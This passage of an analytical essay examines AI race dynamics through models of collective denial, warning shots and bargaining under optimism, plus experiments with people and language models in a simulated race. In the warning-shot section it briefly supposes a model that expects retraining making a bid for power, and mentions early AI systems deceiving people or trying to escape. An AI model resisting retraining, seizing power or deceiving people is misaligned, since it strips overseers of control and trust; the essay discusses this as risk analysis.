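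A developer can also be biased towards judging its system unsafe, in which case it misreads passes as failures and may hold back a safe system. Developers can reduce misreading in either direction by deciding in advance what counts as a failure and having someone with no stake in the result do the scoring. This works less well when test results are ambiguous, such as when a model may have behaved well only because it detected the test.

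### When denial spreads

People in Rabin and Schrag's model have no motive to hold false beliefs. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou instead modeled people who suffer from expecting a bad future and can avoid some of that suffering by denying bad news, but who make worse decisions as a result. Whether denial spreads depends on how one person's mistakes affect the others.

In a simplified version of the model, two laboratories receive evidence that their technology is dangerous. If both accept the evidence and take care, each has an expected loss of 10. If a laboratory denies the danger, it adds 40 to its own expected loss and 40 to the other's. A laboratory also suffers dread equal to its expected loss, unless it denies the danger.

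If B faces the facts, A loses a total of 20 by facing them too and 50 by denying them. If B denies the facts, A loses 100 by facing them (50 in expected loss and 50 in dread) and 90 by denying them. A therefore does better by copying B either way. With the same people and the same evidence, the laboratories may both face the facts or both deny them. Bénabou called the second situation "mutually assured delusion".

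In this model, B's denial of the risk encourages A to deny it too, because B's recklessness harms A and so makes the truth more distressing for A. If an accident at B harmed only B, B's denial would not add to A's dread, and A would continue to acknowledge the risk. Acknowledging it would be even more attractive to A if the accident also sent B's customers to A. Collective denial is therefore most likely when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm both developers.

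The effect is stronger with more laboratories. With two, dread must weigh at least 80% as much as the loss before A joins B in denial. With five, about 24% is enough for one laboratory to join the other four. Denial can also end quickly. If dread weighs 27% as much as the loss, all five may be in denial. But if a regulator or a new chief executive makes one of them accept the evidence, each of the other four would do better to accept it too.

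A laboratory in denial would avoid tests that might bring bad news, even if the tests were free and no rival would learn the results, whereas one caught in the hysteresis trap would want the results because they could help it decide. Avoiding tests does not prove denial, however, since managers may also fear that written evidence of danger would be used against them in court. It is also unclear how well an account of individual dread applies to a company, whose staff may disagree and whose decision-makers may feel little dread.

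### Would a limited disaster stop the race?

Tan argues that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not by itself persuade developers to slow down, though many people expect it to. His examples include an automated trader setting off a financial crash and a power system cutting electricity to hospitals to balance the grid. Developers might then raise their estimate of D, but D cancels out when the rival is certain to release, and a larger D would only increase any saviour premium.

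This treats the disaster as evidence only of how bad a catastrophe would be. A disaster could also lower p by showing that systems are less likely to be safe than developers thought. The table shows how the preemption threshold would change in the earlier example, where I is 20, D is 100 and p is 0.7.

| What the developer concludes from the disaster | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 |
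| A catastrophe would be twice as bad (D = 200) | 28.6 |
| Both systems are less safe than it thought (p = 0.5) | 40 |
| Only its own system is less safe | 80 |
| Only the rival's system is less safe | 0 |
| A catastrophe would be twice as bad, and the rival now has an even chance of waiting | 71.4 |

Tan's conclusion therefore holds only if developers draw certain lessons from an accident. How they explain the accident matters as much as its size. If a rival's system fails because of a method that the whole industry uses, every developer should lower its estimate of its own p. A developer that wrongly blames the rival's carelessness would become more eager to release first. A disaster could also slow the race by changing what developers expect of one another, even if nobody learns anything about the technology.

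Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. One option is to make a developer post a deposit before release and lose it if the system is unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 50 would raise the threshold from 28.6 to 50. The deposit would have to be 200, or twice D, to raise the threshold to 114.3, the level best for the two developers together. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he considers the method more practical for smaller disasters. The alternative is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, and a share of 37.5% would have the same effect in the example.

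*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race at full speed or develop at a slower, safer pace, and that discover a rival's cheating only after a delay. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below the growth that both firms give up by pacing, no equilibrium in which firms choose their strategies without randomizing sustains joint pacing, however short the delay. Suppose joint racing makes profits grow by 25% a year and the safe pace is one fifth of full speed. Pacing then lowers growth by 20 percentage points, so it can't last unless firms put the rate of disaster at 20% a year or more. A warning shot that raised their estimate from 10% to 30% could make a slowdown possible, but wouldn't guarantee one, because joint racing remains an equilibrium if there is any delay in detection. The warning shot would also have to persuade more than one laboratory, since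 in Gan's model restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a common rule.

Nobody can dismiss the damage from a public disaster as exaggeration, as they might a rival's warning, but they may still dispute its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that clear warnings are unlikely. It compares developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realizing that mercury is the poison. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same supplement, adds that the first cases of AI systems deceiving people or trying to escape were so small and clumsy that researchers got used to them.

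Each harmless incident is some evidence that incidents of that kind are harmless, so becoming used to them is not always a bias. It becomes one when developers apply the lesson to much more capable systems. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect more serious warnings before a final catastrophe. Developers frequently replace their models, so a model that expects to be retrained might make a clumsy bid for power instead of waiting until it could succeed. Such an attempt could fail visibly because models are very capable at some tasks and weak at others.

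A disaster would change the beliefs of developers with confirmation bias more if it happened early. Suppose a disaster is ten times as likely if the system is unsafe, and is too obvious to misread. A developer that was 88% sure the system was safe after 20 tests would fall to 43%, and might stop. One that was 99.98% sure after 100 tests would still be 99.8% sure. With collective denial, a disaster could either weaken or strengthen the denial. It might force one laboratory to accept the risk, which would make it easier for the others to do so, but if they all carried on, the future would look worse and denial would become more tempting.

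A larger disaster is harder to misread, but it may also leave governments less able to respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another LessWrong essay, considers a severe pandemic that someone creates with the help of AI. Governments could be too busy with the outbreak to regulate AI, while the laboratories continued to develop it at nearly the same speed.

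## Bargaining over a slowdown with over-optimistic parties

Developers that take a warning seriously still have to agree on who slows down, by how much, and what each gets in return. If racing would leave both worse off, there should be an agreement that both prefer. Political scientists face the same puzzle about why two sides go to war instead of settling, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. One common answer is that each side expects to win and therefore demands more than the other will concede.

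### When a deal is possible

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple bargaining model that has since become standard. Two sides can divide a prize peacefully or fight for all of it, and both suffer losses if they fight. Neither will accept less in a deal than it expects to get by fighting. The divisions that both prefer to a fight make up the bargaining range.

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize of 100, and racing lowers each one's expected payoff by 15. Wasted spending might account for 5 of that, and the added danger for the other 10, such as one extra percentage point of risk of a catastrophe with a D of 1,000. If each developer correctly puts its chance of winning at one half, it expects 50 − 15 = 35 from racing. Any split of the prize that gives both at least 35 is at least as good for them as racing, so each developer's share can range from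 35 to 65.

Now let w_A and w_B be the chances of winning that developers A and B believe they have, and c_A and c_B the costs they expect. A deal exists only if

w_A + w_B − 1 ≤ (c_A + c_B)/V.

Only one developer can win, so the left side is zero when their estimates are consistent. When the estimates add up to more than one, the developers are mutually optimistic. The right side, 0.3 here, is their combined cost of racing as a share of the prize.

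| Chance of winning, as each sees it | Cost of racing, as each sees it | Least that each will accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 55 | None |
| 0.6 | 5 | 55 | None |

The developers in the last row are no more confident of winning than those in the second row, who can still agree, but they dismiss the danger of a catastrophe and count only the wasted spending. Optimism about winning and optimism about safety can therefore each prevent a deal without the other. Smaller errors of both kinds can also prevent one together. If each developer puts its chance of winning at 0.63 and its cost at 12, each demands 51, and the total of 102 exceeds the 100 available.

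Two developers can still reach a deal when one is very confident of winning, if the other is modest about its own chances. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.4, A demands at least 65 and B at least 25, so they can agree to give A anything from 65 to 75. A would reject an equal split, which an outside mediator might suggest first.

A larger prize makes the same optimism more damaging. If the prize is worth 300 and the costs stay at 15, each developer with a belief of 0.6 demands 165, and there is no deal. Politicians who describe AI as decisive for the future of the world may therefore make agreement harder, even if they don't change anyone's estimate of who will win.

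If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a race offers less and is more dangerous than its supporters think, the bargaining range is also wider. The dangers they list include a takeover by a misaligned system, misuse by whoever controls the technology, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They add that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. A laboratory that trusts its own safety work has some reason to discount the risk of a misaligned takeover, but it would underestimate the danger of racing if it dismissed the other risks too.

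Optimism also does more harm when the winner takes everything. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), a research review, describes a study of legal disputes by Andreoni and Madoff (2007), which found, both in theory and in an experiment, that settlement is less likely under a winner-take-all rule than when a judge can award part of the claim. Suppose each of two developers expects to end up with a slightly better system than the other. If customers would split roughly according to quality, each developer might expect 55% of the market and demand 40%, which leaves room for a deal. If the better system would take the whole market, each might put its chance of winning at 80% and demand 65%, which makes a deal impossible because the demands add up to more than the whole market.

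### A slower race instead of a divided prize

These deals divide the prize, which two laboratories might do by sharing revenue, computing power or access to each other's systems. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can usually pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

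Two laboratories could also agree to slow down without dividing the prize, by testing for longer and otherwise continuing to compete. Suppose the prize is worth 100, racing costs each laboratory 15, and the slower contest instead costs each 8 in delayed income. If each still expects to win 70% of the time, the slower contest is worth 62 to each and the race only 55. Both prefer the slower contest, although their beliefs would have ruled out any division of the prize.

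Optimism about safety still blocks this kind of agreement. A laboratory that puts the cost of racing at 5 expects 65 from the race and sees no reason to give up 8 to avoid that cost. Optimism about winning matters only if a laboratory thinks its advantage depends on speed. If it expects a 70% chance of winning a race but only 60% at a slower pace, it values the slower contest at only 52 and refuses the agreement.

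Optimistic litigants sometimes make a similar arrangement. Yildiz describes "high-low" contracts, in which the two sides go to trial but agree beforehand that the defendant will pay a high amount if it loses and a low amount if it wins. Each side can still bet on winning, and both avoid the most extreme awards. A joint testing rule would likewise let each laboratory keep believing that it will win the race, so negotiators would not first have to settle who was ahead.

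Either kind of agreement also needs each side to believe that the other will keep it. Suppose two laboratories agree to split the prize of 100 equally, but one of them could race in secret and raise its chance of taking everything to 0.8. After subtracting the usual 15 for racing, it would expect 65 from cheating, compared with 50 from keeping the agreement. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and it can prevent a deal even when both sides judge their chances and the dangers correctly.

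Dividing the prize creates a second commitment problem, because the winner has to hand over the loser's share after winning. If an advanced AI system gave its owner overwhelming power, nobody could force the owner to hand it over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar problem among countries, and consider preventive war particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

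### Can both sides rationally expect to win?

Fearon gave three reasons why both sides might expect to win. Emotion may bias their estimates, as when leaders come to believe that their own soldiers are braver. The question may be so complex that analysts with the same facts reach different answers. Or each side may know something the other does not, such as the quality of its own troops.

Only the last, private information, is consistent with full rationality as game theorists usually define it, because two parties with a common prior and the same information hold the same beliefs. But private information alone doesn't explain why the two sides don't tell each other what they know. Fearon argued that each has a reason to misrepresent it. A laboratory with a disappointing next model would get better terms if its rival thought the model was excellent, so the rival has little reason to believe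 any laboratory's boasts about an unreleased model.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism would not lead rational parties to fight, even if they could not share their information. They illustrated this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays.

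A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, since she would probably beat a random roll, and so would a naive Bob. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way and also declines with a 4. Now each plays only with a 5 or 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and they should decline with that too. If both play only with a 6, they are certain to tie and pay the fee for nothing. Rational players therefore never play, whatever they roll.

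For the same reason, a laboratory that sees its rival turn down a reasonable deal should suspect that the rival has a strong system. Fey and Ramsay proved the result for any conflict in which the parties have a common prior, both can see that a fight is about to begin, and either can choose a settlement instead. It even holds for some biased parties, such as those that ignore bad news. But it requires Alice and Bob to draw the right conclusion from each other's willingness to play. The naive players, whom Eyster and Rabin would call fully cursed, play whenever both roll a 4 or more.

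The result can also fail if the parties start from different probabilities, as Fey and Ramsay acknowledged. Suppose Alice and Bob settle ties with a game of skill, and each is convinced they would win it 80% of the time. When both roll a 6, each expects to gain about 0.6 before the fee, so they play. Bob's willingness to play doesn't change Alice's mind, because she already believed that he overrated his skill. Two laboratories would be in the same position if each trusted its own engineers more than the evidence warrants.

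Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that optimism can lead even rational parties with a common prior to fight. They objected to the assumption that either side can choose a settlement, because it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their model, one side makes a final offer and the other accepts it or fights.

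Suppose laboratory A makes the offer and racing costs each side 15 out of 100, as before. B has an unreleased system that is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning the race, or weak, with a 30% chance. B knows which it is, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A strong B will accept nothing below 55, while a weak B will accept 15. If A offers 55, B always accepts and A keeps 45. If A offers 15, A keeps 85 when B is weak, but a strong B refuses and A expects only 15 from the race. The low offer gives A an average of 50, so A makes it and the laboratories race half the time.

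Even when A and B race, a deal that both would accept exists. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.5 and a strong B puts its own at 0.7, so they would accept no less than 35 and 55, which leaves 10 to divide between them. They race anyway because A bets that B is weak and makes a low offer, which a strong B rejects. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic if it is confident enough that B is weak to make the low offer, which here means putting the chance of a strong B at or below 57%. They call B optimistic if it really is strong. On those definitions, the two sides fight in this model if and only if both are optimistic.

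Fey and Ramsay discussed a similar example in their original paper. Once B turns down the offer, A knows that B is strong and would willingly offer 55, but the rules of the game don't allow a second offer. They argued that if the two had a "hot line", one of them would call. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) added that when either side can start a fight alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. In a later paper, they found that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about their chances.

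Laboratories fit neither model perfectly. No laboratory can impose a slowdown on a rival that prefers to race, which supports Slantchev and Tarar's objection. But laboratories can keep talking after a refusal, as Fey and Ramsay had in mind. The chance of a second offer helps only partly, because a weak B that expects a better one has a reason to refuse the first. A would then learn less from the refusal and might have to give 55 to a rival that would have accepted 15.

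### Lasting optimism and expected news

Two sides may struggle to agree if each is convinced that it is stronger and knows that the other thinks the same of itself. Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* shows that this depends on how long their optimism will last. The model drops the assumption of a common prior and lets the two sides bargain over many rounds. In each round, chance decides who makes the offer, and the prize shrinks if the other side refuses. Making the offer is an advantage, because the other side will accept a little less to avoid further delay. Optimism means that each side overrates its chance of making the later offers.

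Suppose the prize is worth 100 today, 60 in the next round and nothing after that. Whoever makes the offer in the next round can keep all 60, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. If each side is certain that it will make that offer, each demands at least 60 today. Those demands total at least 120, which is more than the prize is worth, so the two sides wait and lose 40 between them.

With two more rounds, the prize is worth 100, 60, 36 and finally 21.6. Each side is still certain that it will make every later offer.

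| Round | Value of the prize | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 21.6 | Whoever makes the offer keeps everything |
| Third | 36 | No deal, because each side expects 21.6 from waiting |
| Second | 60 | A deal, in which the side making the offer keeps 38.4 and gives up 21.6 |
| First | 100 | A deal, because each side expects only 38.4 from waiting |

In the first round the two sides need 76.8 between them, so they agree at once. They are as optimistic as before, but both can see that their optimism would cause a damaging deadlock later. Each side is therefore willing to accept modest terms earlier and has less to gain by waiting. Yildiz proved that two sides will agree immediately if they know that both will remain optimistic for long enough.

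Yildiz's theorem applies only to optimism about shares in a future agreement. Yildiz noted that parties may still wait if they are optimistic about what they could get without an agreement. A laboratory that expects to win the race outright is optimistic in this way, like a litigant who expects a favourable verdict, so Fearon's condition is the better guide to its behaviour. Yildiz's theorem fits a laboratory that expects to slow down eventually but thinks it will be able to dictate the terms next year.

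A slowdown among the leading laboratories would need the consent of more than two parties. According to Yildiz's review, Ali (2006) found that lasting optimism can delay agreement when more than two parties bargain, although the delay becomes very short if they can make offers in quick succession.

Delays can be much longer when each side expects the other to lose its optimism. In another paper, Yildiz lets the two sides learn about their bargaining strength as they negotiate. A side that thinks it is strong expects the evidence to confirm this, so it waits for the other side to see that evidence and accept its terms. The other side waits for the same reason. They settle once learning becomes too slow to justify more waiting.

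For example, suppose a round of tests in three months will show which of two laboratories is ahead. Both will then agree that the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, and they will give it 80 of the 100. Each laboratory now thinks there is a 70% chance that it is ahead, so it expects to get 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62, after the tests. If three more months of racing would reduce each laboratory's payoff by 5, each demands 57 today. They cannot reach a deal because these demands add up to 114.

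Without the tests, the same two laboratories could agree today. Each would put its chance of winning at 0.62 and expect 47 from racing, so a deal would have to give them 94 between them. The prospect of better information delays them, and one will be disappointed when the results arrive. They could avoid the delay by running the tests now.

In Yildiz's model, the parties know from the start that they will wait and roughly for how long. They may lose about 17% of the prize by waiting to learn, and about half by waiting for a deadline. AI developers might wait longer than the model suggests, because each new generation of systems provides new evidence about who is ahead and renews each side's hope that the evidence will persuade the other.

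The evidence for these effects comes mostly from lawsuits. Yildiz cites Watanabe's 2006 study of malpractice insurance cases, which took 1.7 years on average to settle. Watanabe used optimism and learning to explain such delays. Yildiz also reports an objection from Farber and Bazerman, who argued that optimism alone cannot explain why parties settle more often when an arbitrator has to choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can pick any figure.

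### The offers of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said, "I would prefer that," but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, take it to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

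The condition was that all competitors pause, and Amodei said the obstacle was enforcement. Taken at face value, this is Fearon's commitment problem. The two men preferred a joint pause to a race, so neither their confidence in winning nor their view of the dangers prevented a deal. Better monitoring might therefore help, but it would not guarantee a stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, trust must be high for endless racing to be unlikely regardless of what the firms expect of each other. At intermediate levels of trust, a partial improvement in monitoring can even make an early stop harder.

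The answers are weak evidence of what either firm would sign, though. Neither executive, as quoted, said how long a pause would last, what it would cover or who would check it. The condition was also so demanding that they could agree to it without giving anything up.

A laboratory's response to a detailed offer that outsiders could enforce would be better evidence of why it won't slow down. If only the commitment problem kept it from agreeing, it would accept an offer that left it better off than racing. A laboratory that was too sure of winning would demand a larger share of the prize or reject any rule that reduced its advantage in speed. One that was too sure of its own safety would reject even a delay that did it little harm and left its chance of winning unchanged. A laboratory with a real lead in speed or safety might respond in the same way as an overconfident one, so the reasons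 for a refusal would still need checking.

Gan cites Amodei and the AI Futures Project for the related objection that a laboratory may lose commercial leadership to a rival if it slows its research. This explains why a laboratory would not slow down alone. The objection applies to a joint slowdown only if the laboratory doubts that the others would comply or thinks that it would lose its lead at the slower pace.

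On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast laboratories develop their systems.

The signatures are therefore little evidence of whether the companies could agree on a slowdown. No company had to give up speed or a share of the prize by signing, so one certain of winning had no more reason to refuse than one that expected to lose. The accord also avoided the enforcement problem that Amodei had raised in January, because a company could keep racing without breaking it.

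The audits could still make a later deal easier by correcting optimism about safety. In the earlier example, two laboratories that put their chances of winning at 0.6 and the cost of racing at 5 could not agree. If auditors convinced both that the cost was really 15, each would lower its demand from 55 to 45, and a deal would be possible. If each laboratory put its chance of winning at 0.7, the same audits would not be enough to make a deal possible, because a safety audit doesn't show who is ahead.

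Audits might also delay an agreement at first. If each laboratory believes it is the safer one, each may expect the auditors to confirm this and the other to accept stricter limits as a result. Both would then have a reason to put off serious negotiations until the auditors reported, as in Yildiz's account of learning. Auditing the leading laboratories soon and at the same time would shorten the wait.

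## Experiments with people and language models

The formal models show how mistaken beliefs would affect a race or a negotiation, but they can't show whether people hold such beliefs or act on them. Experiments can show this, because researchers set the dangers and rewards and watch what people do. One recent experiment recreates an AI race. Older ones study a single bias at a time, in lawsuits, new markets and simulated wars.

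### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants online for their race. Each participant played a technology company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move took the company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so participants didn't know which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

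In each round, each company earned 1 point if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the Safe one 0.6. The company that had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, they split the prize.

When a race ended, a winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in that race. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe. The maximum was 10% for some pairs, 60% for others and 90% for the rest. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything. A company that lost the race faced no such risk and kept its points from the rounds.

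Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more Safe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often that person played Unsafe.

Neither hypothesis held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, Unsafe moves made up 55.8% of choices when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play either. The researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results had differed from what their model predicted, and there the figure was 64.0%. (A caption in the paper gives this last difference the wrong way round.)

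The clearest other pattern in the data was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe after a rival had done so. The effect had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no choice. For a participant who had just played Safe in a level race, a rival's Unsafe move would raise the chance of playing Unsafe from, say, 50% to about 65%.

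The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. In the preregistered mixed-effects regression, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise the same person's chance to 57%. That regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. If two rivals drive each other to play Unsafe throughout a race, the baseline may include some of that influence, so the smaller figure could be an underestimate.

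*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides mixed evidence for the claim in its title. If both companies had just played Safe, being one step further ahead lowered a participant's chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%. But if the participant had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same lead was associated with a slightly higher chance, about 54%. In a simpler regression that left out interactions between these factors, the lead had no clear effect.

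Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the first of these results as a fear of falling behind, but the payoffs could explain it more simply. A participant who is certain to lose earns 1.4 points more per round by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and runs no risk of a setback. If the catastrophe were shared, however, even a developer in last place would be exposed to the danger it created.

### Was it a mistake to ignore the risk?

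Whether participants ignored the evidence of danger depends on what they could have earned by playing differently. A maximum risk of 90% rather than 60% does not by itself show that they did.

Suppose each participant had to choose either Safe or Unsafe and keep to it. By Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, a Safe company expects 59 points against a Safe rival and 5.4 against an Unsafe one. With a maximum risk of 60%, an Unsafe company expects 48.6 against a Safe rival and 27.2 against an Unsafe one, so playing Unsafe is better if the chance that the rival is Unsafe is above 32%. With a maximum risk of 90%, the Unsafe company's payoffs fall to 12.2 and 6.8, and playing Unsafe is better only if that chance is above 97%. By this calculation, almost everyone should have switched to Safe at 90%.

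But participants could mix the two kinds of move, and most of the danger comes from playing Unsafe too often. The next table shows the approximate payoff in a nine-round race against a rival that plays Unsafe at random 56% of the time, the average rate among participants.

| Unsafe moves out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 59 | 43 | 34 |
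| 6 | 82 | 54 | 37 |
| 7 | 98 | 57 | 32 |
| 8 | 105 | 54 | 23 |
| 9 | 107 | 48 | 12 |

The most profitable number of Unsafe moves falls only from seven to six when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Participants played about five in both cases, so they lost very little by treating the two risks alike, though they were slightly more cautious than was most profitable. They were further from the most profitable choice when the maximum risk was 10%. Playing Unsafe every time would have earned the most, but they played it less than two thirds of the time.

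This calculation treats the rival's moves as fixed, but real rivals tended to copy the other player's moves. Playing Safe is worth more against a rival who responds by playing Safe too. Two participants who both played Safe throughout would have earned 59 points each, well above what the average participant could expect at either of the higher risks. However, the trust this requires is hard to sustain, because a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe is enough to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that move is worth about 97 points.

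So the experiment gives little reason to think that participants misjudged the danger. Their play fits the argument that competition alone can make people take risks. But it doesn't rule out biased beliefs, because Fernández Domingos and Han didn't measure how likely participants thought a setback was. Participants answered a survey after the race about what they had expected of their competitor, but the paper doesn't include an analysis of the answers.

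Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more. When players strongly favour the more profitable strategies, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99% at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. To fit the experimental results, the researchers had to make imitation much noisier, so that players copied a strategy earning 50 more points only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With that much noise, the model's fit to the data is weak evidence for its explanation of why people played as they did.

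The experiment has other limits. Its findings about rivals and race position are exploratory and show only associations, since a rival's last move was partly a reaction to the participant's own earlier moves. The danger was private, so nobody could protect others by holding back. No participants developed the technology alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payment for each Unsafe move.

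### Language models in the same race

AI laboratories increasingly use AI in their own work, so a company might one day let a language model advise on a release decision or make it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors.

The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most are small, cheap models rather than the strongest their makers offer. Each model played against a copy of itself, producing 60 sequences of moves for the comparison.

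Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The table shows this for the five models for which Pham and colleagues reported results by maximum risk.

| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
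|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the strategy that earns two identical players the most. Two Safe players get 59 points each, while two Unsafe players expect 61.2 each at a maximum risk of 10% but only 6.8 at 90%.

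The models differed most from people in how varied their sequences of moves were. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three, and nearly all of the two Claude models' sequences fell into two. Even a model whose average is close to the human one may therefore behave unlike people. For example, GPT-5.4-nano's moves depended little on the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

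This lack of variety could matter if many companies relied on the same model. Human decision-makers differ, so some companies may be cautious when others are rash. Companies that delegate to copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, and if that choice is wrong, no company would hold back. If companies delegate to different models, one with a cautious model can gain by switching to an aggressive one. With a maximum risk of 60%, a company whose model always plays Safe expects 5.4 points against one whose model always plays Unsafe, but it could get 27.2 by switching to the other model.

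Delegating the decision to a language model would not necessarily keep a manager's biases out of it. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the models' instructions, with six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play (a correlation of −0.015). An overconfident manager who wrote the instructions could therefore get a recommendation that reflected his own attitude and mistake it for independent advice.

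Pham and colleagues also tried races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three companies, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83.7% and 87.0%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies, although the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests it would. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and number of companies.

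It is uncertain whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this closely for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended partly on which letter stood for which move.

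Larger models would probably do better on such questions, so these failures may not occur in the models a laboratory would consult. The test is still worth repeating on those models, because a recommendation to release can look sensible even if it is based on errors about the situation.

### Self-serving estimates and failed settlements

Participants in the AI-race experiment did not have to estimate an uncertain danger or chance of winning. In an experiment published in 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer asked people to estimate the outcome of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same material from a real case. Each guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and the pair then tried to settle while their legal costs mounted.

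Some pairs learned their roles before reading the material and others afterwards. Among pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, and the motorcyclist's guess was on average about $18,600 higher than the driver's. Among pairs who learned their roles afterwards, 6% failed to settle, and the average gap was about $6,900.

This matters for the dispute about mutual optimism because both sides had read the same pages, so private information cannot explain why they expected different verdicts. Bluffing doesn't explain it well either, since they were paid for accuracy. The participants had no stake in the accident and no history with each other, yet an arbitrary role changed how they read the evidence.

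*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis combining the new data with the old put most of the weight on no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless called their replication a success, because the results pointed in the same direction and participants who knew their roles gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. That difference in how they weighed the arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

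Their verdict seems generous. The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but the original gap of 22 percentage points is probably too large to use as an estimate for other settings. The computer laboratory may have weakened the bias by removing some ordinary pressures of bargaining, in which case the effect between real rivals could be larger than in the replication.

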